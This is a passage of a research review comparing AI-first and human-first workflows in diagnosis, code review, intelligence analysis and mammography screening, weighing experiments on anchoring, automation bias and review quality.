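Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial, and physicians who received the AI's opinion first came within two points of its average score. The researchers credit their structured workflow. That is plausible, but only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience may explain part of the improvement.

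A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The argument in *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' summary of the *JAMA* essay, relies on the finding that collaboration improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them, compared with the AI alone, when the AI was better. Most of the 106 experiments predate current language models.

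There is little evidence specific to language models in medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only ten that met its criteria. In the two that compared overall scores for diagnosis and treatment, physicians with AI scored 4.9 points higher than physicians without it. But the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, ran from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the AI alone, physicians with AI did not always do better than it did.

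Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science*, often cited in this argument, compared an AI system with physicians who did not use it. The system, MAI-DxO, asks questions and orders tests as a case unfolds. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that it was right in 83% of very difficult cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against their 47%. This is strong evidence that the AI is better than those physicians working alone, but it doesn't show what happens when a physician reviews the AI's answer. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, also reported TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult.

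By the formula for final accuracy, a physician who wrongly changes 5% of the correct answers from an AI that is right 83% of the time must correct about a quarter of its errors to match its accuracy. With PULSE, which was right 57% of the time, she would need to correct only about 7%. All five of the human-first specialists who used PULSE nevertheless finished below its score, while at least one specialist and one resident in the concurrent group finished above it. The objection therefore describes a real risk, but some physicians in these studies avoided it.

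Some replies concern patients' preferences rather than accuracy. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. These preferences matter, but they could change if the AI's results were clearly better.

Two of the essay's four authors have commercial positions in autonomous care, as epocrates points out. That is a reason to check how they selected studies, but it doesn't refute the studies themselves. The studies' age is also a weak objection, since newer models are generally more capable and would probably strengthen the case for AI alone.

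Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, objects more convincingly in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on measurable steps, such as listing diagnoses or following guidelines, does not necessarily mean that patients do better. He cites a Kenyan trial in which AI improved documentation but not the main clinical outcome. Most of the studies in the *JAMA* argument used written cases or actors, so they cannot show which kind of care leaves patients healthier.

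Written cases also favor the AI because someone has already collected the relevant facts. This advantage matters less than it once did, because in Google's study g-AMIE asked about more of the warning signs on the examiners' checklists (64%) than the two human groups did (40% and 52%). But a text interview still can't reveal swollen ankles that the patient hasn't noticed.

The evidence against physician review also comes mostly from designs that let the physician change anything. A clinic could give reviewers a narrower task, such as checking the draft for invented facts, missing allergies and emergencies, and require a second opinion before anyone replaces the AI's diagnosis. That would preserve the kinds of corrections Google's overseers made well and make reviewers less likely to replace a correct diagnosis. None of these trials tested such a design.

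## Experiments in code review

A doctor who consults an AI is working toward her own diagnosis, but a code reviewer always checks work done by someone or something else. The question of who goes first is therefore about the review comments. In an AI-first review, the reviewer reads an AI's list of problems before or while reading the code. In a human-first review, she writes her own comments before seeing the list.

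### What an approval covers

After commenting on a pull request, a reviewer can leave general feedback, request changes, or approve the changes as ready to merge, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that projects can also require approval from a set number of people before anyone merges a change.

Programmers have had to work out what a reviewer vouches for by approving a change. Corbet (2007), in *RFC*, raised this question for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, where a "Reviewed-by" tag was supposed to document the oversight a change had received. Under a draft definition, the tag meant that, in the reviewer's opinion, the change was appropriate and had no serious technical problems left.

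An approval in this sense covers the whole change, including the lines nobody commented on. A reviewer who looks mainly where an AI commented still vouches for the rest.

### Starting from ChatGPT's review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested whether starting from an AI's review helps a human reviewer. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, reviewed six small programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list. Each program had a Java and a Python version, and the versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 defects across the twelve versions. About 70% made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it, and the rest made it behave wrongly.

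The developers worked under three conditions:

- **No AI.** They wrote a review from scratch.
- **ChatGPT's review.** They started from comments by GPT-4, which they could keep, edit or delete.
- **Complete review.** They started from comments that described every planted defect. The researchers wrote these, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told the developers that they were AI output.

The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

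| | No AI | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted defects reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Problems of any kind reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, kept from the supplied review | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Total time, average | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

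Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more problems than those who worked without AI, but no more of the planted defects. ChatGPT's own reviews included an average of 42% of these defects. If the developers had kept those and found half of the rest, as people did without AI, they would have reported about 71%. They reported 50%, so they found only about one in seven of the defects ChatGPT had missed.

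This estimate is rough, because it combines an average with a median, and the defects ChatGPT missed were probably harder for people too. The experiment was also small, and its regression results suggest that ChatGPT's review could plausibly have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted defect. But the pattern fits errors of omission, in which people overlook what the machine hasn't flagged.

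The additional problems tended to be minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 (no need to fix before approval) to 3 (a reason to block the change). The planted defects averaged 2.2, the other problems that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other findings averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only moderately, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little. Tufano and colleagues describe the planted defects as high-severity, which somewhat overstates their average rating of 2.2. ChatGPT missed one that was certainly severe, a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

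Judging by the line counts, an AI's review appears to narrow what people comment on. Part of this effect comes from the experiment's design, since everyone who reviewed a program in the same condition received the same comments and kept most of them. Their reviews would have overlapped even if they had all read every line. The overlap still matters to a team that assigns two reviewers to a change hoping they will notice different things.

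An experiment by Fregnan and colleagues with 106 participants, summarized by Tufano and colleagues, provides better evidence that the way code is presented affects where reviewers focus. Reviewers were more likely to find a bug in a file they saw early than in one they saw late. An AI that sorts the files, or comments on only some of them, could plausibly have a similar effect.

Reviewers took longer when given either kind of review, though the differences were not statistically significant. Even correct comments take time to read and check against the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar result from a randomized trial at Meta, where an AI turned reviewers' comments into proposed fixes. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw the fixes, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes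 on reviewers' screens, so that they had to click to read them.

Confidence was a poor indicator of review quality. Developers rated a review that listed every planted defect only 0.3 points higher than one that listed about half.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own comments, which would make the order human-first. Their results give a reason to try this, but they did not test it.

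### What AI reviewers catch now

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested models newer than the GPT-4 of that experiment on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people had found, either in review or after the merge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 named the bug in its first five comments 47.7% of the time. Claude Opus 5, released five months later, did so 71.9% of the time, at about three dollars a review.

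The models' scores dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 pull requests from two large private codebases. In the open-source projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 23% in the private code. To find the others, a reviewer had to know the project, read other files or run the program. Some reviews also failed because the model accepted a misleading description of the change or a misleading code comment. This resembles AI echoing, except that the model repeats the author's view instead of the reviewer's.

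Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best model together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but they did not test people working with the model. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in the benchmark, so people score 50% by construction, and the model found 64.2% of the other half. The calculation assumes that people would still find all the bugs they find now if they could see the AI's comments. Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

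The benchmark also doesn't score the model's other comments. Opus 5 made about five of these per review. Some were presumably useful and some wrong, and a person would have to read them all.

A harder test is whether an AI can reject wrong code that looks right and passes its tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this with three Claude 5.5 models in November 2026. The models reviewed 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model could read the code and run its own tests before accepting or rejecting a change. It reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

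| | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 |

Even the best setting let through 25 of the 55 wrong changes. Among Django changes that pass the benchmark's tests, one in six is wrong. At that rate, 83% of changes would be correct without a reviewer, compared with 91% of those that Opus accepts at high effort.

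These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may check behavior that the original bug report didn't require, so accepting the change could be defensible. The bug report clearly required the tested behavior for only six changes, and Opus at high effort accepted one of them, but six cases are far too few to estimate an error rate. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that puts code through AI review before it is shared, although the results don't make AI review look good.

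Across all models and settings, the models accepted a wrong change 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the written comments described what was wrong with it. (Language models classified the comments, and no person checked the classifications.) A team that followed the AI's verdicts would merge all 290 changes, while a person who read the comments and made the decision herself might stop those 111. This favors a design in which the AI supplies criticism without a verdict, provided that people read the criticism even when the AI treats it as unimportant.

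Opus could often reproduce the official fix from memory. At high effort, it accepted more of the wrong changes when it could recall the whole fix (57%) than when it could recall only part (31%). Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may compare a change with the fix it remembers instead of checking the change against the bug report. Problems with well-known fixes may also just be harder to review.

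### What developers prefer

Developers decide how to use AI review tools partly by what feels helpful. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, studied this at WirelessCar, a Swedish company that makes software for connected cars. Ten developers each reviewed two real pull requests from the company's code. For one, an AI summarized the change and listed possible problems before the developer began. For the other, the AI only answered questions. Both versions could search the code and the written request behind the change.

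The researchers designed the question-answering version partly in response to Tufano and colleagues' finding that AI comments draw reviewers away from other code. This version is closer to human-first work but not strictly human-first, since a developer could consult the AI before forming her own view.

The developers generally preferred getting the AI's review upfront, especially for large pull requests and unfamiliar code. One developer would also choose this for small, low-risk changes and let the AI do most of the work. The developers were more inclined to ask their own questions when they knew the code well or wanted full control of the review.

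The developers' preference doesn't show that they found more defects, because the study did not count defects. Developers who don't know the code have the most to gain from an overview but are the least able to notice what it leaves out. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people liked and trusted the system least in the conditions in which they handled its wrong advice best. Developers here may likewise have preferred the design with which they catch fewer defects, or the upfront review may really have helped. We can't tell which from an experiment with ten people and no count of defects.

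Some of the developers saw the risk. One said, "I might get a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and miss something else. The same developer proposed having the AI summarize what the code does, looking for issues without its help, and then asking it whether there were any more. This is close to the order Tufano and colleagues recommend, since the AI's list of problems comes last. Another developer thought the upfront AI review would help most with colleagues who skim a change and approve it. That seems right, because anchoring does little harm if the reviewer wasn't going to look for defects anyway.

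### Labeling code as AI-written

Labeling AI-written code would be an easy safeguard if reviewers read more carefully when they know an AI wrote it. In the survey *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), about half of the respondents said they scrutinize AI-written code more strictly than human-written code.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) measured reviewers' eye movements. Thirty-two software practitioners reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage had a label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

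An eye tracker recorded how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between rests. Shorter jumps suggest closer reading. Participants spent longer on labeled code, by about 5 seconds (a third) on one six-line passage and 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line passage. There was little difference on very short passages. The length of the jumps typically changed by only two or three pixels. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people took more time over labeled code but did not review it more thoroughly, although many said they had.

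I put less weight on the second half of that conclusion. Someone who reads a line twice at the same pace spends more time on it without making shorter jumps, and a second reading can be thorough. The extra time may also reflect use of the displayed prompt rather than suspicion. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some moved back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. A label without a prompt might have had a smaller effect.

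Twelve of the 32 participants also applied different criteria to code with the AI label. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on logical errors. The label could therefore make a trusting reviewer less likely to find a logic bug.

The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many people found them. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), a larger experiment, did measure decisions. Its 385 participants reviewed a change and accepted or rejected a suggested revision labeled as coming from a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did, with people accepting more wrong revisions when the code was complex. A team that wants fewer bad approvals would probably gain more from smaller, simpler pull requests than from labels.

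### What a stronger AI reviewer would change

The complete-review condition in the 2024 experiment was meant to imitate a much better AI. Developers kept nearly all the comments and so reported nearly all the planted defects. The result that AI help did not increase the number of important defects found therefore depended on GPT-4. A reviewer who starts from a current model's comments would probably find more important defects than one who works alone.

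The finding about reviewing time depends less on the model. Developers given the complete review took as long as those given ChatGPT's review, because they still checked the comments. A better AI would save reviewing time only if people checked less, which would leave more of the overseeing to the AI.

Where people look is also a separate matter from how good the AI is, although a better AI makes it less costly. Let *a* be the share of defects in the AI's review and *m* the share of the remaining defects that the person finds. If the person keeps everything correct in the AI's review, then

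defects found = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *m*.

By a rough estimate from the 2024 experiment, *m* fell from about 50% to 14% when people started from ChatGPT's review. The table shows how much a drop of that size would worsen results with AI reviewers of different quality.

| Share of defects in the AI's review | Found if *m* = 14% | Found if *m* = 50% | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42% | 50% | 71% | 21 points |
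| 72% | 76% | 86% | 10 points |
| 90% | 91% | 95% | 4 points |

A team using a strong AI could lose most of its reviewers' independent judgment and see only a small fall in the total number of defects found. But the missed defects might be ones that people are well placed to find. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were relatively good at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while the AI was relatively good at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. Bugs that depend on knowledge of the project, which a developer who has worked on the codebase for years may have, were also harder for the AI to catch.

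The 50% value for *m* comes from people who had no AI, and it may be too high for the defects a strong AI misses. A direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would have reviewers submit their own comments before seeing the AI's, and would compare their final reviews with those of people who had the AI's comments from the start.

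## Experiments in intelligence analysis and security judgments

An intelligence analyst may never learn that an assessment was bad, whereas a team that merges a bad code change may find out within days, when the program fails.

### What analysts produce and when they learn they were wrong

Intelligence analysts usually write reports that give decision-makers the most plausible explanation or forecast of a situation. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) divides this work into gathering evidence, building an argument from it, and writing the narrative. The evidence is often poor. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) explains that most information from human sources is second-hand at best, and that someone may have manipulated it before it reaches the analyst.

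Intelligence analysts get slow feedback on their accuracy, or none. Some questions, such as what a foreign leader intended, never get a clear answer. An assessment that calls an event "likely" isn't refuted when the event fails to happen. Warnings can also prevent what they predict. If a government doubles the guard at an embassy after a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have been right or wrong.

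When feedback does arrive, it may be too late to help. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US agencies believed the country had mobile biological weapons facilities. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) recalls what a commission told the president in 2005: virtually all the information came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The agencies had discounted or ignored contrary evidence. (IARPA is the research organization of the US intelligence agencies.)

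An AI's errors are harder to catch in intelligence analysis than in medicine or code. A doctor who doubts an AI can order another test, and a programmer can run the code, but an analyst may have only the reports the AI has already processed. She also can't learn from experience which of its claims to distrust, because she rarely finds out which were true. Her agency can't calculate how often analysts catch the AI's errors when nobody knows whether the assessments are true. Researchers get around this by using simple tasks with known answers, or scenarios they have written themselves.

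### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had a short guide to the distinguishing features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features partly or completely hidden.

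In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from a supposed AI or a supposed human analyst, described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct. Because everyone answered before seeing the advice, the experiment measures how far advice moves people who have already given an answer, but it doesn't test AI-first work.

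Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts the first answer about half the time, so people gave way in at most 46% of disagreements. The veterinary radiologists who answered first gave way in about 5%. Skill probably explains much of the difference, since people who are guessing have little reason to defend their answer. During practice, the participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing.

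Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in experience with AI, which they measured with an index combining participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. With AI advice, the predicted switching rate was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. Their explanation is that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more are selective.

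The fall in switching among participants who knew the most about AI is less certain than it looks, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions testing that knowledge correctly. Switching is also a poor measure of automation bias, since it includes changes from wrong to right. The share of AI-prompted changes that were improvements is more useful. Among participants who had done badly during practice, it rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as experience with AI increased. The more experienced participants may simply have taken more care, since there is no obvious reason why knowing about AI would help anyone match pictures of wings.

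The researchers used practice scores to measure self-confidence. After AI advice, people with no correct practice answers switched answers more than 25% of the time, and people with perfect scores switched 18% of the time. But a practice score measures skill at least as directly as confidence, so the experiment can't distinguish people who know the answer from people who only feel sure.

Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points overall. This description had more influence on people who already trusted AI and on those with perfect practice scores. People with perfect practice scores switched about 20% of the time for the tested AI and 16% for the untested one.

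### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
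| Followed the AI when it was wrong* | 18% | 8% |

*Easier rounds only, adjusted for differences between the groups.

The paper's text gives switching rates of 11.6% for the public and 6.5% for the cadets. The rates in its tables are higher, but in both versions the cadets switched about three-fifths as often as the public. The cadets also paid more attention to how extensively the AI or analyst had been tested. By the text's figures, they switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not. The public's rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

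Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets better judges of advice, though they say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task to begin with, since they were right 77% of the time in practice and the public 52% (first row of the table). If both groups were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice, then when the AI was wrong, the public would have ended with the correct answer about 34% of the time (52 minus 18) and the cadets about 69% (77 minus 8). Of that 35-point gap in the AI-error catch rate, 25 points would have existed before anyone saw any advice.

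The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in other ways. Members of the public came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, while the cadets took it in May 2025.

In the same analysis, experience with AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The analysis used a smaller sample and looked only for a steady rise or fall, so this result doesn't refute the earlier curve. However, the evidence for the curve comes from switching rather than mistakes.

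The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that people are more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. The sample sizes suggest a problem with the 45% figure, which appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, so rejections would make up about 90% of the rounds with correct advice. That is possible only if the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

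### From aircraft to written assessments

Identifying aircraft is much more like a soldier's work at a screen than an analyst's work on a report. The answer is usually visible in the picture, the decision takes seconds, and the advice comes without reasons. An analyst with a week to write can question an AI's claim and look up its sources. But an AI that writes well can give plausible reasons for a wrong conclusion, which the supposed AI in these experiments never did.

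The harder rounds are the closest match to intelligence work. Some of them hid one feature completely, so nobody could verify the answer. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3.5 points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. Kahn and colleagues sensibly left those rounds out when they counted mistakes, so the cadets' good record comes from rounds in which a careful person could see the right answer.

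The influence of an adviser's reputation is probably the finding that applies best to analysts' work. An analyst who can't check a claim has to rely on what she knows about the system that made it, so a statement about how well the agency has tested that system could affect her more than it affected participants who had a picture to look at. Neither experiment tested errors of omission, because the AI never failed to report something important.

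A British experiment is closer to written analysis. *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (Akue, 2026) describes a master's project at Brunel University whose participants have worked in law enforcement or intelligence. They read an ambiguous counter-terrorism case with five suspicious signs, such as unusual travel, each with a plausible innocent explanation. Four of the five groups also see an AI risk score. The project is also meant to examine whether people feel less responsible for a decision when an AI seems to have resolved the uncertainty.

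The project was due to finish in September 2026. Its page at the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, is dated July 2026 and has no results. With about 24 people per group, only a large difference would be easy to detect. Because the case has no right answer, the experiment could show that a score influences people, but not that it causes them to make errors.

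### Sorting reports before the analyst reads them

An agency may collect far more reports than its analysts can read, which makes triage attractive. CREST, a British research center on security threats, describes a test of a triage tool called TIDE (Team Information Decision Engine). An analyst reads some reports and scores how interesting each one is. The software infers rules from her scores, for example that messages from a certain sender or place matter, and uses them to rank all the reports. She can then read only the highest-ranked reports.

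Postgraduate students and several people from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory acted as the analysts. They had more than 450 simulated intercepted messages in a scenario about a terrorist attack planned for a Western European city. Most came from civilians or military police and were irrelevant.

| | No TIDE | TIDE | TIDE with colleagues' scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, range across risk levels | 59–74% | 63–88% | 66–92% |
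| Agreement with the correct scores | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.70–0.87 |
| Consistency with own earlier scores | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.88–0.92 |

In the last two rows, 1 means perfect agreement about the ranking and 0 means none. People with TIDE scored 18 to 22% of the reports themselves, compared with 65% for those without it, and finished 59 minutes sooner on average.

These are good results for a machine-centered feature, but the accuracy figure includes irrelevant messages correctly dismissed, and most messages were irrelevant. CREST reports that TIDE users identified a greater proportion of the terrorists' messages, but doesn't give the number they missed. The developers did design the tool to favor false alarms, so that it would be less likely to hide something important.

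TIDE learns what matters from the analyst, which creates a problem similar to AI echoing. If she starts by assuming that the target is a railway station, TIDE may rank messages about a stadium low, and she may never read the ones that would change her mind. Some of the gain in consistency could also arise this way, since the software applies her earlier preferences to everything that follows.

The researchers could measure accuracy only because the expert who wrote the scenario had also supplied the correct scores. In a real agency, nobody would know that an unread report had mattered. An agency could partly remedy this by having someone read a random sample of the low-ranked reports each week and count how many deserved attention.

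### First impressions and later evidence

A triage tool also influences which reports an analyst reads first. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) examined how early beliefs affect the treatment of later evidence. The researchers worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. The study did not involve AI.

Twenty-four employees of a large research company, half of them with experience as intelligence analysts, investigated the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause remains disputed. The participants considered three explanations: a crewman rammed the powder bags too hard, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches of 15. After each batch, they divided 100 points among the explanations according to how likely each seemed.

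The first two batches of evidence favored the ramming and planted-device explanations. Later batches included evidence against both, so friction had the best support overall, according to the researchers' ratings. Half of the participants used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). In this method, the analyst fills in a table rating how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and focuses on the evidence that contradicts them.

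| Average points | Ramming | Friction | Planted device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With ACH, after 15 items | 43 | 23 | 35 |
| With ACH, after 60 items | 36 | 32 | 32 |
| Without ACH, after 15 items | 38 | 30 | 32 |
| Without ACH, after 60 items | 43 | 29 | 29 |

In both groups, ramming led after the first batch and again after the last, which looks like anchoring. But in the group without ACH, friction overtook it after the third batch (37 points to 35). The participants disagreed with the researchers about how strong some of the evidence was, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Every participant also received the batches in the same order. To show that order caused the result, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the evidence for friction first.

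Cheikes and colleagues found clearer evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The more likely participants thought an explanation was, the more strongly they rated later evidence as supporting it. They rarely mistook which way evidence pointed (14 times in 984 ratings), but they gave too little weight to evidence against explanations they favored. Some of this pattern could have a cause other than bias, since an engineer who finds mechanical accidents plausible would rate both early and late evidence for them highly.

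An earlier experiment avoided lopsided evidence. Cheikes and colleagues recount that in 1989 Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner gave pairs of US Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario and asked where the enemy would attack. The reports that followed supported the two most likely routes equally. The analysts still tended to grow more confident in whichever route they had chosen, and sometimes dismissed contrary reports as deception.

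These findings point to a risk in both designs. An AI that picks the first fifty reports can steer an analyst without stating any conclusion. In a human-first design, the analyst's own recorded judgment can also steer them.

### Whether structured techniques help

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step methods that make an analyst's reasoning explicit and guard against bias. ACH is the best known, and a critique tool could automate much of it. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that AI makes this kind of analysis more achievable, because it takes so much time and labor by hand. That would be a clear benefit if ACH worked.

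In the Iowa experiment, ACH greatly reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience as analysts, but not among experienced analysts, for whom it was designed. Among the inexperienced, the correlation between people's beliefs and their ratings of later evidence was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. However, each of these groups had only five or seven members, and people using ACH rated each piece of evidence as they read it, while the others rated it all at the end.

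Dhami and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 50 working analysts to use ACH or not. Those who used it skipped some of its steps, the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent. In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami had reported that analysts trained in ACH were slightly less accurate than those without the training.

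Mandel and his colleagues got a much larger improvement by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging the answers of several analysts. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, which is a reason to collect their judgments before any of them sees an AI's answer.

An AI that only helps analysts fill in an ACH table would have the method's main weakness, which is that a biased analyst can enter biased scores. The AI could instead score the evidence before seeing the analyst's scores, and the software could show only the rows where the two differ. The analyst would then have to defend her scores in those rows. But the AI's scores might also be wrong, and she would have no quick way to check them.

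ACH also has no built-in protection against several reports that come from one dishonest source. For example, ten rows of evidence from Curveball would have made the claim that Iraq had mobile weapons facilities look well supported.

### Tools that respond to the analyst's reasoning

CISpaces, a prototype that Toniolo and colleagues designed with professional analysts, addresses the problem of shared sources. The analyst lays out her evidence and the conclusions she draws from it. The software represents these as arguments that hold unless something defeats them, such as a reason to doubt a witness. It then works out which sets of claims can be accepted together, each of which is a possible hypothesis. The software also records where information came from and who processed it, so the analyst can see when two reports depend on the same person.

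CISpaces is human-centered because it works on the analyst's own reasoning. Toniolo and colleagues contrast it with tools that collect and display data. They cite a study in which Baber and colleagues watched professional analysts and students identify suspects. Baber and colleagues concluded that tools for collating information don't help people deal with conflicting evidence or explore hypotheses.

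The evaluation of CISpaces was based on the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard way of asking whether people find a tool useful and intend to use it. The analysts responded well, and complained mostly about the interface and moving data in and out. Toniolo and colleagues say the AI methods improve performance in intelligence analysis, but users' approval is weak evidence for that, as the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues suggested.

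IARPA's *REASON* program is the purest critique design among these tools. IARPA wants software that works like a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. The analyst writes the report herself, and the software only comments on her draft, pointing out evidence she hasn't considered (including contrary evidence) and strengths and weaknesses in her argument. Steven Rieber, who managed the program at its launch, said that busy analysts often lack the time for structured methods, according to SC Media's *Novel AI for better intel reports under development at IARPA*.

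In 2023, IARPA told prospective contractors that an independent team would set about 25 problems for each part of the system in each round of testing. For each problem, the software could return up to eight pieces of evidence from a fixed collection that included at least 25 years of output from 20 or more major news outlets. Each phase would end with an exam that analysts took individually. The software also had to distinguish a well-reasoned draft from one that was only persuasive or well written. This matters because software that rewards good prose would approve the AI-written drafts that most need checking.

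No results from these tests appear to be public as of December 2026. IARPA planned in January 2023 for the work to take nearly four years, and said success was not guaranteed. The contractors could not connect their systems to outside models such as GPT-4, so any results may understate what a critic built on a current model could do.

None of the studies in this section gave analysts an AI-written assessment to approve or correct, the machine-centered design most like the drafts that doctors now receive. Even good results would not settle the choice between designs unless some of the analysts started from such a draft.

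A tool like REASON might have helped in the Curveball case by showing the analysts the contrary reports. It would have done less about the agencies' other failure, which was that evidence of the fabrication never reached the policymakers.

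## Trials and deployments in clinics

Breast screening gives radiologists feedback that intelligence analysts lack. A cancer that a radiologist misses usually grows, and when it is diagnosed a year or two later, radiologists can review the old scan. Screening programs also screen enough women to measure rare mistakes. Several programs have now used AI on routine patients.

### Two designs in one German program

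In Germany's mammography screening program, two radiologists independently read each woman's four images. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 12 sites that added an AI to this routine. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023.

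The AI, from the German company Vara, scored every scan. Its triage feature, which is machine-centered, tagged the least suspicious scans, about 57% of the total, as "normal" in the worklist before anyone opened them. Its safety net covered the most suspicious 1.5%. The software displayed nothing at first, but if the radiologist judged one of these scans normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision. Radiologists got no help from the AI with the scans in between.

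The AI group consisted of women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%). They recalled women at similar rates, 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. These rates combine the effects of both features, but the study also reports counts for each.

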